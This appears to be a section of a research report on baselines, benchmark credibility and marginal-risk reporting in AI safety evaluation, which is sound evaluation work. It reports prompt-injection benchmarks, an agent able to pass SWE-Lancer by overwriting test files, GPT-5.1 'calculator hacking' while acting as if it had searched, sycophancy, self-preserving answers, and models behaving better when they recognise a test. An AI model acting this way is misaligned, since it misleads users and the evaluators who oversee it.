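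Even perfect information wouldn't stop the gradual increase shown in the table. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that developers might count the models they expect from competitors as well as the ones that already exist. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

The two baselines suit different decisions. To decide whether stricter safeguards on one model would prevent any harm, a developer needs to know what attackers can already do with other models. To decide whether the overall level of risk is tolerable, a government or developer needs to compare it with the world before AI. Reporting both takes little extra work once the developer has collected the data. In the invented example, the fifth developer would report "2 points above the best available model and 10 above no AI". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines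 in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends only that developers make clear which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

Pre-AI baselines will also become harder to measure. The biology trial had to block AI summaries on search pages to create its control group, and people who have used AI throughout their education may search the web less well than people did in 2022. A trial from a few years ago may end up providing the best estimate of what people could do without AI.

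### Which reference do company policies use?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as choosing between fixed historical standards and the additional risk from their own model. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Companies revise these documents often (Google DeepMind's changed twice in 2025), so the table describes the wording as of October 2025.

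| Company | Reference | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer that passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, and would then press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI | Another developer's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if overall risk did not rise meaningfully, but would say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer |
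| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind might adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta | The world without this particular model | A model is "critical" only if the threat could not occur without it |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Microsoft considers only the additional capability |
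| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | A model crosses the threshold if it adds material uplift |

Microsoft's reference clearly includes other AI models, but Amazon's is "existing tools", which may or may not include them. A reader who sees "no material uplift" in an Amazon report would need to know whether it does.

Meta's test has a logical problem when several similar models exist. If two models could each enable the same attack, removing either one would still leave the attack possible, so neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues describe a parallel from liability law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five operators liable.

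Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to prevent standards from falling. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so a developer can't justify a less safe design by pointing to an unsafe competitor.

### Similarly safe models in the EU code

Developers can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory has lighter duties for a given risk if it shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. For example, it doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk.

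A reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have passed the code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the code, developers count as knowing enough about their own models. They rarely know a competitor's closed model in such detail, so the reference will often be one of their own earlier models, as in system cards.

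The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or below the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". And the developer must know of no difference between the models, or any other reason, that suggests a material increase in risk. A lower score counts as safer here because the concern is what the model can do.

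The benchmark condition could be very strict or very lenient. If a new model and the reference are equally capable, the new model has only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher than the reference on all of five unrelated benchmarks, so some tolerance is necessary. But suppose the reference scores 60% on a 200-question benchmark and the new model scores 62%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +12 points. A developer might call the 2-point rise negligible because chance could easily explain it, even though the data are also consistent with a 12-point increase in a dangerous capability.

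The code addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information about the reference. Uncertainty should therefore count against the claim that the models are similar. A developer could decide in advance on the largest increase it would accept, say 3 points, and claim similarity only if the whole interval lies below that. The 200-question test would not support the claim, so the developer would need a larger one.

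The code lets developers disregard minor capability increases that don't materially increase risk, and it doesn't require them to use the same reference model for every release. Small increases could therefore add up, as in the five-release example, if each new model became the reference for the next. The full assessment of a reference model provides some protection. So does the rule that if a reference no longer qualifies, the developer must find another within six months or take on the full duties. A developer could also check for this buildup by comparing each new model with the first reference it used.

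Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether signatories may also justify weaker safeguards against misuse and accidents by pointing to a competitor's model. For safeguards against model theft, the code does appear to allow comparison with models that anyone can download.

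## Which safety benchmarks have credible baselines?

Under the EU code, a developer can use benchmark scores to argue that a new model is about as safe as an older one. The argument is only as good as the baselines behind the scores. A credible baseline passes six tests:

1. Someone measured it, or calculated it exactly from the answer key and the scoring rule. A guess about what experts would probably score doesn't count.
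2. It includes the trivial rule that scores best on the official metric, which is often not random guessing.
3. The baseline system and the model faced the same items, and the same judge and software scored both.
4. The evaluator states its margin of error, unless the figure is exact.
5. It belongs to a stated version of the benchmark, and other people can run it again.
6. It fits the claim. A guessing rate can support "this model has some ability", but not "this model is safe to release".

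Finding the best trivial rule can take some searching. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that prints the whole database passes 40%. The additional 2% are tasks where the scorer only checks whether the reply contains certain text from the database. On the retail tasks, by their count, printing the database raises the pass rate from about 6% to nearly 10%.

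### How often benchmarks pass

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) rated 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two team members reviewed each benchmark and gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. The 24 include BBQ, TruthfulQA, MACHIAVELLI and an early version of the MLCommons benchmark that became AILuminate.

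For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the makers neither tested the same model more than once nor reported the uncertainty of their results. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the published results, and for another four, only part of what was needed. Most of these benchmarks would therefore fail the test on uncertainty, the test on rerunning, or both.

Three of the 14 criteria for a benchmark's design concern baselines: the metric's lowest and highest possible values, human performance, and random performance. Reuel and colleagues publish the ratings for each criterion on a website set up for continuous updates. For checking baselines, these ratings are more useful than the overall design score. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 points reasonably good, and a benchmark with full marks on the other 11 design criteria and zero on these three would still average 11.8. A benchmark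 could also meet the random-performance criterion by stating the guessing rate, even if a constant answer scored much higher.

Reuel and colleagues also advise designing benchmarks that can reliably detect a 1% improvement, but they left this out of the ratings, along with other advice that depends on context or is hard to verify. The standard is demanding. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% with 80% power takes about 39,000 questions per model if the two results are independent, according to the sample-size formula from the section on noise.

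Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks comes closer to the six tests. Four of its 13 items on reporting cover statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the results, the scores of non-AI baselines and the scores of trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, and none met all 13 items. These benchmarks test skills such as programming and web browsing, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety benchmarks.

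SWE-Lancer, which is based on freelance programming jobs, met seven of the 13 items and missed all four of those just described. An agent could also score 100% on it by overwriting the files that test its work. A trivial baseline would not have revealed this flaw, because an agent that did nothing would presumably have failed the tests.

For safety, the best count comes from a survey published in May 2026. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks by whether they also measure usefulness:

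| What the benchmark measures | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 24 |
| Safety and usefulness, as separate scores | 12 |
| Safety and usefulness, in one combined score | 3 |
| Over-refusal | 1 |

On most of the 24 safety-only benchmarks, an agent that does nothing will look safe. This is especially common in tests of whether agents resist human control, where five of the six benchmarks measure safety alone. Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard that includes over-refusal, a combined measure of safety and usefulness, and confidence intervals from repeated runs. The standard doesn't explicitly require a trivial agent's score, though the first two items would usually expose such an agent.

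Li and colleagues' own experiment shows why a trivial agent is still worth running. They tested 12 models on four benchmarks, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which both test resistance to hidden instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded 0% of the time on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following every instruction they meet, and note that the models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces.

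The two benchmarks differ enough that both results could be right. But agents that follow every instruction should have followed InjecAgent's too, and reading the scale backwards would also produce similar rankings everywhere. Testing an agent that does nothing would help settle the matter. It can't carry out an attacker's instruction, so its true attack success rate is 0%, and if the software reported 100%, the scale would be reversed.

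### Ten safety benchmarks

The table applies the six tests to one baseline for each of ten benchmarks. Some baselines come from the benchmarks' makers, some come from later work, and some follow directly from the scoring rule. "Partly" means the baseline passes the test for some uses of the score, or that readers would have to do some of the work themselves.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Measured or exact | Best trivial rule | Same conditions | Uncertainty known | Can be rerun | Fits the claim |
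|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Two small models | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| R-Judge | Always "unsafe" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AgentHarm | Do-nothing agent | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| InjecAgent | Do-nothing agent | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| XSTest | Refuse all, or answer all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RefusalBench | Refuse all, or answer all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
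| BBQ | Always "unknown" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| WMDP | Random guessing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| TruthfulQA | One person's answers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| MACHIAVELLI | Random player | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A program that refuses everything would beat AILuminate's reference, so the reference isn't the best trivial rule. It supports only claims about relative safety, and only MLCommons can rerun the official test.

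**R-Judge** passes all six tests only because Wang and colleagues calculated the score of the best trivial rule, always answering "unsafe", which gets an F1 of 0.690. Li and colleagues summarise the original results as 74.4% accuracy for GPT-4o and roughly random performance for most other models, but R-Judge's headline metric is F1. If the 74.4% is an F1 score, GPT-4o beats the trivial rule by about 5 points, much less than its lead over random guessing.

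The exact floor also helps readers interpret small differences. OpenAI's o3-mini beat the floor by 1.2 F1 points, but the typical standard error of a model's F1 in the audit was 1.8 points. On F1 alone, o3-mini can't be distinguished from a program that always gives the same answer. The dataset version also matters, because the R-Judge paper describes 569 records but the current files contain 571. Wang and colleagues therefore identify the exact release they used.

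**AgentHarm.** An evaluator would have to run a do-nothing agent on AgentHarm to find that agent's exact safety score. Li and colleagues class the benchmark as measuring safety alone, but its public release includes harmless versions of the tasks, which evaluators can use to tell refusal from inability.

**XSTest** has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 harmful ones. A program that refuses everything handles 44% of the prompts correctly, and one that answers everything handles 56% correctly. Both score zero on Youden's J. XSTest passes all six tests only if the developer reports refusal rates for both the harmless and the harmful prompts.

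On **RefusalBench**, the same two programs also score zero. The "partly" ratings are there because the judges on the online leaderboard changed and because J depends heavily on which prompts count as dangerous.

**BBQ** tests social bias with questions that have three options, one of which is some form of "unknown". That option is correct for the ambiguous half of the items, where the text doesn't contain the answer, and wrong for the other half, where it does. Always answering "unknown" therefore scores 100% on the ambiguous half and 50% overall, compared with 33% overall for random guessing.

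BBQ's bias score also fails to expose a program that always answers "unknown". For ambiguous items, the formula multiplies the bias by the error rate, so the program shows no bias because "unknown" is the correct answer. For the other items, the formula divides by the number of answers that name a person or group, which is zero for this program, so the score is undefined. A developer who reports only the bias score or only the ambiguous items could therefore make such a program look ideal. Readers need the accuracy on both kinds of item, and even then a gain may come from better reading comprehension.

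**WMDP** has 3,668 four-option questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Lower scores are meant to be safer, so the target is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Shortcuts complicate that use, because question writers often make the correct option longer and more carefully qualified than the others. A model with no dangerous knowledge could then score above 25% by picking the longest option, and a drop from 60% to 35% might mean that all of the knowledge has gone or only most of it. An evaluator can find the true floor by showing a model the four options without the question. A score far below 25%, such as 5%, could also be a sign of knowledge, because a model must recognise the correct answers to avoid them reliably. But if the evaluator counts refusals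 as wrong answers, the low score may only reflect refusals.

**TruthfulQA** has 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. When it came out in 2021, the best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with a human baseline of 94%. That baseline comes from one participant who answered a sample of the questions, so it doesn't show how much people vary. A model that scores 92% or 96% therefore can't be ranked against people in general.

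TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a program that always gives that answer would be 100% truthful. To account for this, the benchmark also scores how informative each answer is. Its original multiple-choice version had an unforeseen weakness. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% using patterns in the answer options, without seeing the questions. A new multiple-choice version followed. Scores on the original version are weak evidence of truthfulness unless they are well above 79.6%, and they shouldn't appear in the same column as scores on the new version.

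In **MACHIAVELLI**, an agent plays text adventure games in which unethical choices often earn more points. The benchmark has 134 games and labels for about 572,000 scenes. Harm scores are percentages of the harm done by a player that picks options at random, so the random player scores 100 and an agent that scores 90 does 10% less harm.

A do-nothing agent isn't possible here, because the game continues only when the player makes a choice. But random choice may not be the least harmful simple rule. Always picking the first option, for instance, could cause more or less harm, and an evaluator would have to run it to find out. The random player's average also has a margin of error, which an evaluator can estimate by having it play again. The benchmark reports points earned alongside harm, so a reader can see whether an agent avoided harm by playing badly. A score of 90 means only that the agent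 did 10% less harm than the random player, which could still be a lot of harm.

### Unreadable outputs on InjecAgent

An agent that ends each InjecAgent task immediately never calls the attacker's tool, so it resists 100% of the attacks, and no model can beat that baseline. Real models are also hard to compare with each other, because the main score excludes unreadable outputs and some models produce far more of them than others. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for six models on the same 300 items.

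| Model | Readable outputs | Resistance, readable outputs only | If every unreadable output were a successful attack | If every unreadable output were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 274 | 98.9% | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 238 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 251 | 76.1% | 63.7% | 80.0% |
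| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

On the main score, GPT-4.1-nano leads o3-mini by 6.7 points. But all of o3-mini's outputs were readable, while 52 of GPT-4.1-nano's were not. If attacks would have succeeded in at least 24 of those 52 cases, o3-mini is the more resistant model. Claude 3 Haiku leads DeepSeek-V3 by only 0.8 points. That lead grows to 1.7 points if unreadable outputs count as safe, but Claude 3 Haiku falls 2.7 points behind if they count as successful attacks.

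The unreadable outputs don't seem to occur at random, which makes leaving them out more harmful. More capable models tended to produce more readable outputs (a correlation of 0.55), so the main score is based on nearly all of the items for strong models but, for weak models, only on the items they answered properly. Counting the unreadable outputs as safe would be no fairer, because it would reward a model for failing to use its tools.

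Some comparisons hold regardless of what the unreadable outputs would have shown. Even in the worst case, DeepSeek-R1 resisted 90.3% of the attacks, 3 points more than o3-mini. Sampling error still applies, and is about 2.6 points for a difference between two independent results of this size. A developer reporting a small gain on InjecAgent should publish the number of readable outputs for both models and check that the gain remains under both extreme assumptions.

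### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when most current models score so close to the best possible result that the benchmark can no longer rank them. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 50 InjecAgent cases each. They used the version with more forceful attack prompts because attacks on most models almost never succeeded in the ordinary version. Ten models still had no successful attacks, Grok 4.20 had one, and attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 42% of the time.

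InjecAgent can therefore still identify an unusually weak model, but it gives little information about how the others rank. For a model with no successful attacks in 50 cases, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from 0% to about 7%. If one of the ten models were vulnerable to one attack in 20 and another to one in 1,000, this test would probably not distinguish them.

AgentHarm is getting close to the same state. In the same experiment, where higher scores mean more harm, two models scored 4% and three scored 6%. On 50 tasks, that difference amounts to one fully completed task. The intervals are 1% to 13% for the models at 4% and 2% to 16% for those at 6%. GPT-5.4, one of the two models at 4%, was also the judge, so it graded its own outputs.

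In Wang and colleagues' tests, models from 2024 and 2025 refused between 83% and 100% of the prompts in the harmful half of XSTest, so scores on that half were already close to the limit. The models still differed widely on the harmless half, where Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the prompts, o3-mini refused 30%, and the others refused 15% or less. The published results for AILuminate and the dual-use version of RefusalBench also show room for improvement.

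Saturated scores are especially hard to interpret on tests where doing nothing earns a perfect score. As models improve on InjecAgent, their scores approach that of an agent that never acts, so good judgement is hardest to distinguish from inactivity near the top of the scale. Harder attacks would spread the scores out again, but an inactive agent would still score perfectly. Evaluators therefore also have to measure whether the agent completes the user's task.

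### Calculating a missing baseline

Readers can often calculate a missing baseline themselves. With a public answer key, they can score any constant answer, or a rule such as "pick the longest option", without running a model. BBQ, WMDP, TruthfulQA and R-Judge all have public answer keys. AILuminate's official prompts are private, so outsiders can test such rules only on the practice set, using their own judges.

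Sometimes a few summary figures are enough. On R-Judge, for example, o3-mini's specificity of 0.97 and balanced accuracy of 0.76 are enough to find its recall:

recall = 2 × 0.76 − 0.97 = 0.55.

R-Judge has 301 unsafe records and 270 safe ones, so o3-mini flagged about 166 of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged about eight of the safe ones. Readers can use these counts to calculate other metrics, such as accuracy, which was about 75% for o3-mini and 53% for always answering "unsafe". The model therefore beats the constant answer by 22 points on accuracy, although it barely beats it on F1.

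Readers need each model's response to every item for other checks, such as running a paired test, trying another judge, counting refusals or recalculating a score under different assumptions about unreadable outputs. Wang and colleagues released the logs behind their reanalysis, and Li and colleagues say they released all the materials from their experiment, which covers InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo.

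Such logs also help catch clerical errors. While recalculating the InjecAgent scores on a common set of 300 items, Wang and colleagues found and removed nine extra rows in the raw data for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Nine rows are 3% of a 300-item test, enough to create or hide a small gain.

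## What can a gain over a baseline not show about safety in use?

With a credible baseline, a developer can establish that a model breaks a benchmark's safety standard less often than its reference does on the same prompts. How much harm the model does in use depends on other quantities as well. For one product over a given period, the expected harm is

H = N × Σ qᵢvᵢsᵢ, summed over the kinds of request i,

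where N is the number of requests, qᵢ is the share that are of kind i, vᵢ is the violation rate on real requests of that kind, and sᵢ is the average harm that one violation causes. A benchmark gives an estimate of vᵢ from its own prompts. If vᵢ falls and everything else stays the same, harm falls too. But a new model often brings new users and new uses, and it may fail in different ways.

### Fewer violations per request, more harm

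In the invented example below, a new model halves the violation rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. A mild violation, such as a missing disclaimer, counts as 1 unit of harm, and a severe one counts as 100.

| | Requests | Violations | Mild | Severe | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 million | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 | 3,980 |
| New model, same use | 1 million | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 1,990 |
| New model, three times the use | 3 million | 3,000 | 2,970 | 30 | 5,970 |
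| New model, same use, more severe failures | 1 million | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5,950 |

If use triples, the new model produces 50% more violations than the old one and 50% more harm. In the last row, use stays the same and violations fall by half, but harm still rises by about 50% because the severe share has gone from 1% to 5%. A rise to 3% would cancel the gain. This could happen if a developer trained a model to add disclaimers while its growing knowledge made its remaining failures more dangerous.

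Growth in use is less worrying if the new requests come from people who would otherwise have used a less safe product. Suppose the extra two million requests would have gone to a chatbot with a violation rate of 0.4%. Total violations across the two products would fall from 10,000 to 3,000. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to estimate what people would have done without the new model, as a no-AI control does for a single task.

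The reference may also be unsafe itself. On AILuminate's French weapons prompts, for example, even half the reference's violation rate is about 15%.

### Turning a score into an estimate of risk

Few benchmarks provide the information needed for this calculation. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example with earlier research or industry standards. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative. They also object to calling a failure rate a probability of unsafe behaviour, because it describes results on the chosen prompts, not what will happen in use.

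They recommend multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real conversations. On a benchmark called AIR 2024, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of prompts about sexual content and 84.8% of prompts about violence and extremism, so the two risks look similar. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024, sexual content made up 5.93% of requests and violence and extremism 0.79%. The estimated exposure is therefore 0.194 × 5.93% = 1.15% of requests for sexual content, and 0.12% for violence and extremism, almost a tenfold difference. (The paper's main table swaps some of these figures between the two categories, but its appendix has them right.)

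Within a single category, this adjustment preserves the ranking of models, as Yu and colleagues write, but it can change the ranking on the total. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Llama 3 8B on self-harm, hate and violence, while Llama refused more of the sexual prompts (80.2% against 68.8%). Because sexual requests are so common, Llama's total exposure over the four categories is about 1.4% of requests, compared with 2.0% for Opus. Opus would rank ahead again if violations in the other three categories were more than about 15 times as harmful as those involving sexual content, so the ranking depends on severity weights that the benchmark doesn't supply.

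The adjustment also assumes that a model fails on real requests in a category as often as on the benchmark's prompts. A safety benchmark contains requests that a model should refuse, whereas a real request about sexual content may be for harmless fiction. Some of the 1.15% may therefore be acceptable answers.

Yu and colleagues go a step further with copyright, where they estimate what a platform's failures might cost it in a year.

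| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 3.65 million | A medium-sized platform |
| Share that are jailbreak attempts about copyright | 1% | All jailbreak attempts in WildChat, whatever their subject |
| Share of those that succeed | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench, with fixed jailbreak templates |
| Share of successes that lead to a claim | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
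| Loss per claim | $31,591 | Average of US damages awards on a logarithmic scale |

Multiplying these figures gives 219 successful attacks a year, one costly claim about every two years, and an annual liability of about $14,000, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000.

The last factor is wrong for estimating expected liability because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. Expected liability requires the ordinary mean, which is much higher because a few awards are enormous. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary mean is about $400,000 and the annual liability about $180,000. The estimate for claims is probably too high, because rights holders send takedown notices about material they have found, and they rarely see a chatbot's private replies. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has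 a reliable figure for copyright's share of jailbreak attempts.

The calculation is an illustration, and it is useful as one because it makes every assumption visible. It also shows how little a small gain can change the estimate. Cutting the success rate from 0.6% to 0.5% would lower the estimate by a sixth, while correcting the mean raises it thirteenfold.

They recommend treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in use and adding a safety margin on top, which doesn't fit with their other recommendations. Most prompts on a safety benchmark are harmful and most real requests are not, so the violation rate per request is usually much lower in use. Their own adjustment multiplies the benchmark rate by a number well below 1.

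Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol because it is used more. Yu and colleagues put its share of use at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had about 20 times the use but only 14 times the burden, their formula implies that its responses were somewhat better on average once severity is included. The burden estimate can help decide where an improvement would reach the most people, but not which chatbot a teenager should use.

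### Hazards that the test leaves out

A violation rate covers only the hazards someone thought to include. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger known risks, and five test weaknesses that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety benchmarks usually ignore, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for risks nobody had anticipated. Most of the benchmarks (143) use single-turn exchanges, so they can't detect harm that builds over a long conversation.

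Only 72 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, and Yu and colleagues' first recommendation is that all benchmarks do so. Their ten recommendations also include searching for new failures with automated tools and outside contributors, drawing prompts from real conversations, and continuing to revise the benchmark with the people affected by the harms. Careful statistics can't replace this work. Gautam and colleagues, who repeated their Norwegian tests to check that the scores were stable, say that domain experts must still judge whether such a score measures what matters where the model will be used.

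OpenAI found a hazard of this kind in ChatGPT, where GPT-5.1 sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this "calculator hacking" and know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 models they studied. A better score on tests for sexual content or deception would not have revealed this behavior.

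### Comparing tests with real conversations

The same OpenAI study provides rare evidence on whether a gain in testing predicts a gain in use. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour through successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Nine of the 20 are kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI's system cards also report scores on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so the team could check whether a better score went with a lower rate of misbehaviour in use.

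When a misbehaviour's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Nine categories over three releases give at most 27 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be 40% or 70%. Even so, these were large changes, and a small gain on these prompts is presumably a worse guide.

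The team's alternative is to simulate deployment. They take real conversations with the previous model, delete its last reply, and have the new model write one instead. This predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the same comparisons. The simplest baseline was a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall, partly because many rates had hardly changed. It also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, when the real figure was 35.2. The team attributes this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real software.

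Misbehaviour rates in use also change without a new model. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions account for some of this variation, so changes in traffic alone may cause less. But the weekly variation could still easily hide an improvement of a few percent in the violation rate.

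Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the simulation with WildChat. The WildChat version picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but weak support for any claim about a small difference.

### Attackers who keep trying

AILuminate leaves out attackers who adapt to a chatbot's replies, and a test with one attempt per prompt can't represent them. Suppose each new wording of a forbidden request independently has a 0.2% chance of success. An attacker then needs 500 attempts on average. Halving the rate doubles this to 1,000, which might discourage someone typing by hand but not someone using a program to send requests. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 86% to 63%. Once an attacker publishes a wording that works, others can copy it, and the average rate over all wordings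 no longer describes the risk.

### The model inside a product

Developers usually run benchmarks on the model alone, while many products add software that calls tools, splits up requests or combines several answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, lists neglect of how models interact with people and other systems among the main weaknesses of current benchmarking practice.

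*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both on their own and inside three kinds of wrapper. Two wrappers lowered the overall safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which divides a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

Individual models' scores changed much more, and in opposite directions. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. If Opus had led Llama 4 by 30 points without this wrapper, it would have trailed by more than 5 points with it.

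Part of the 7.3-point change comes from measurement rather than extra unsafe behaviour. The map-reduce software dropped the answer options from most of the copies' questions, which made a multiple-choice test open-ended. Gringras found that this difference in format alone can move a safety score by 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical items, and the two formats also need different scoring methods. But the 7.3 points are about five times the 1.49-point gain that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1, so a gain of that size on the bare model may not carry over to a product.

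### When a model recognises the test

Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. OpenAI's team asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from every type of test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its answers seemed to depend on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, it mentioned that it might be in a test less often, in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

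*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested. A model that makes no such remarks may still recognise the test. In the six open-weight models the paper covers, an internal signal that separated tests from real use barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested.

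A new model can score better than an old one without being safer in use if it recognises more tests and models behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose both models violate the standard on 2% of prompts they recognise as tests and on 4% of all others, including requests in use. If the old model recognises half the test prompts and the new one recognises 90%, their measured rates are 3% and 2.2%. The new model appears to have improved by 0.8 points, although users would see no difference.

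The evidence that recognizing a test makes models behave better is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests from HarmBench under different framings. Telling the models that a grader would assess their response cut average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real cut it to 12.2%. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes these models more careful, in which case the first result is weak evidence about the effect of tests in particular. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect.

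The effect can also depend on the kind of test the model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its written reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than as a test of its safety. Recognizing a test could therefore make a model look less safe than it is.

Other researchers change a model's internal activity directly. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening the signal for test recognition in a Llama-based model cut its rate of self-preserving answers from 56.7% to 39.9%, but suppressing the signal had almost no effect. If recognition had been hiding bad behaviour in the ordinary test, suppressing the signal should have raised the rate. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more after Anthropic suppressed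 internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

Such experiments can exaggerate the role of recognition, because the same internal parts of a model may also control refusal. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive when it wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their normal level nearly eliminated such remarks and also reduced refusals. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. An evaluator who saw only that both had fallen might have concluded that the model refused because it had noticed the test.

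### Why failures and regressions still matter

An evaluator needs only one genuine example to show that a model can give dangerous help. The prompt doesn't have to be typical of real use, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate how many people will send it. A benchmark can therefore be good evidence of a particular failure even if it is poor evidence of safety.

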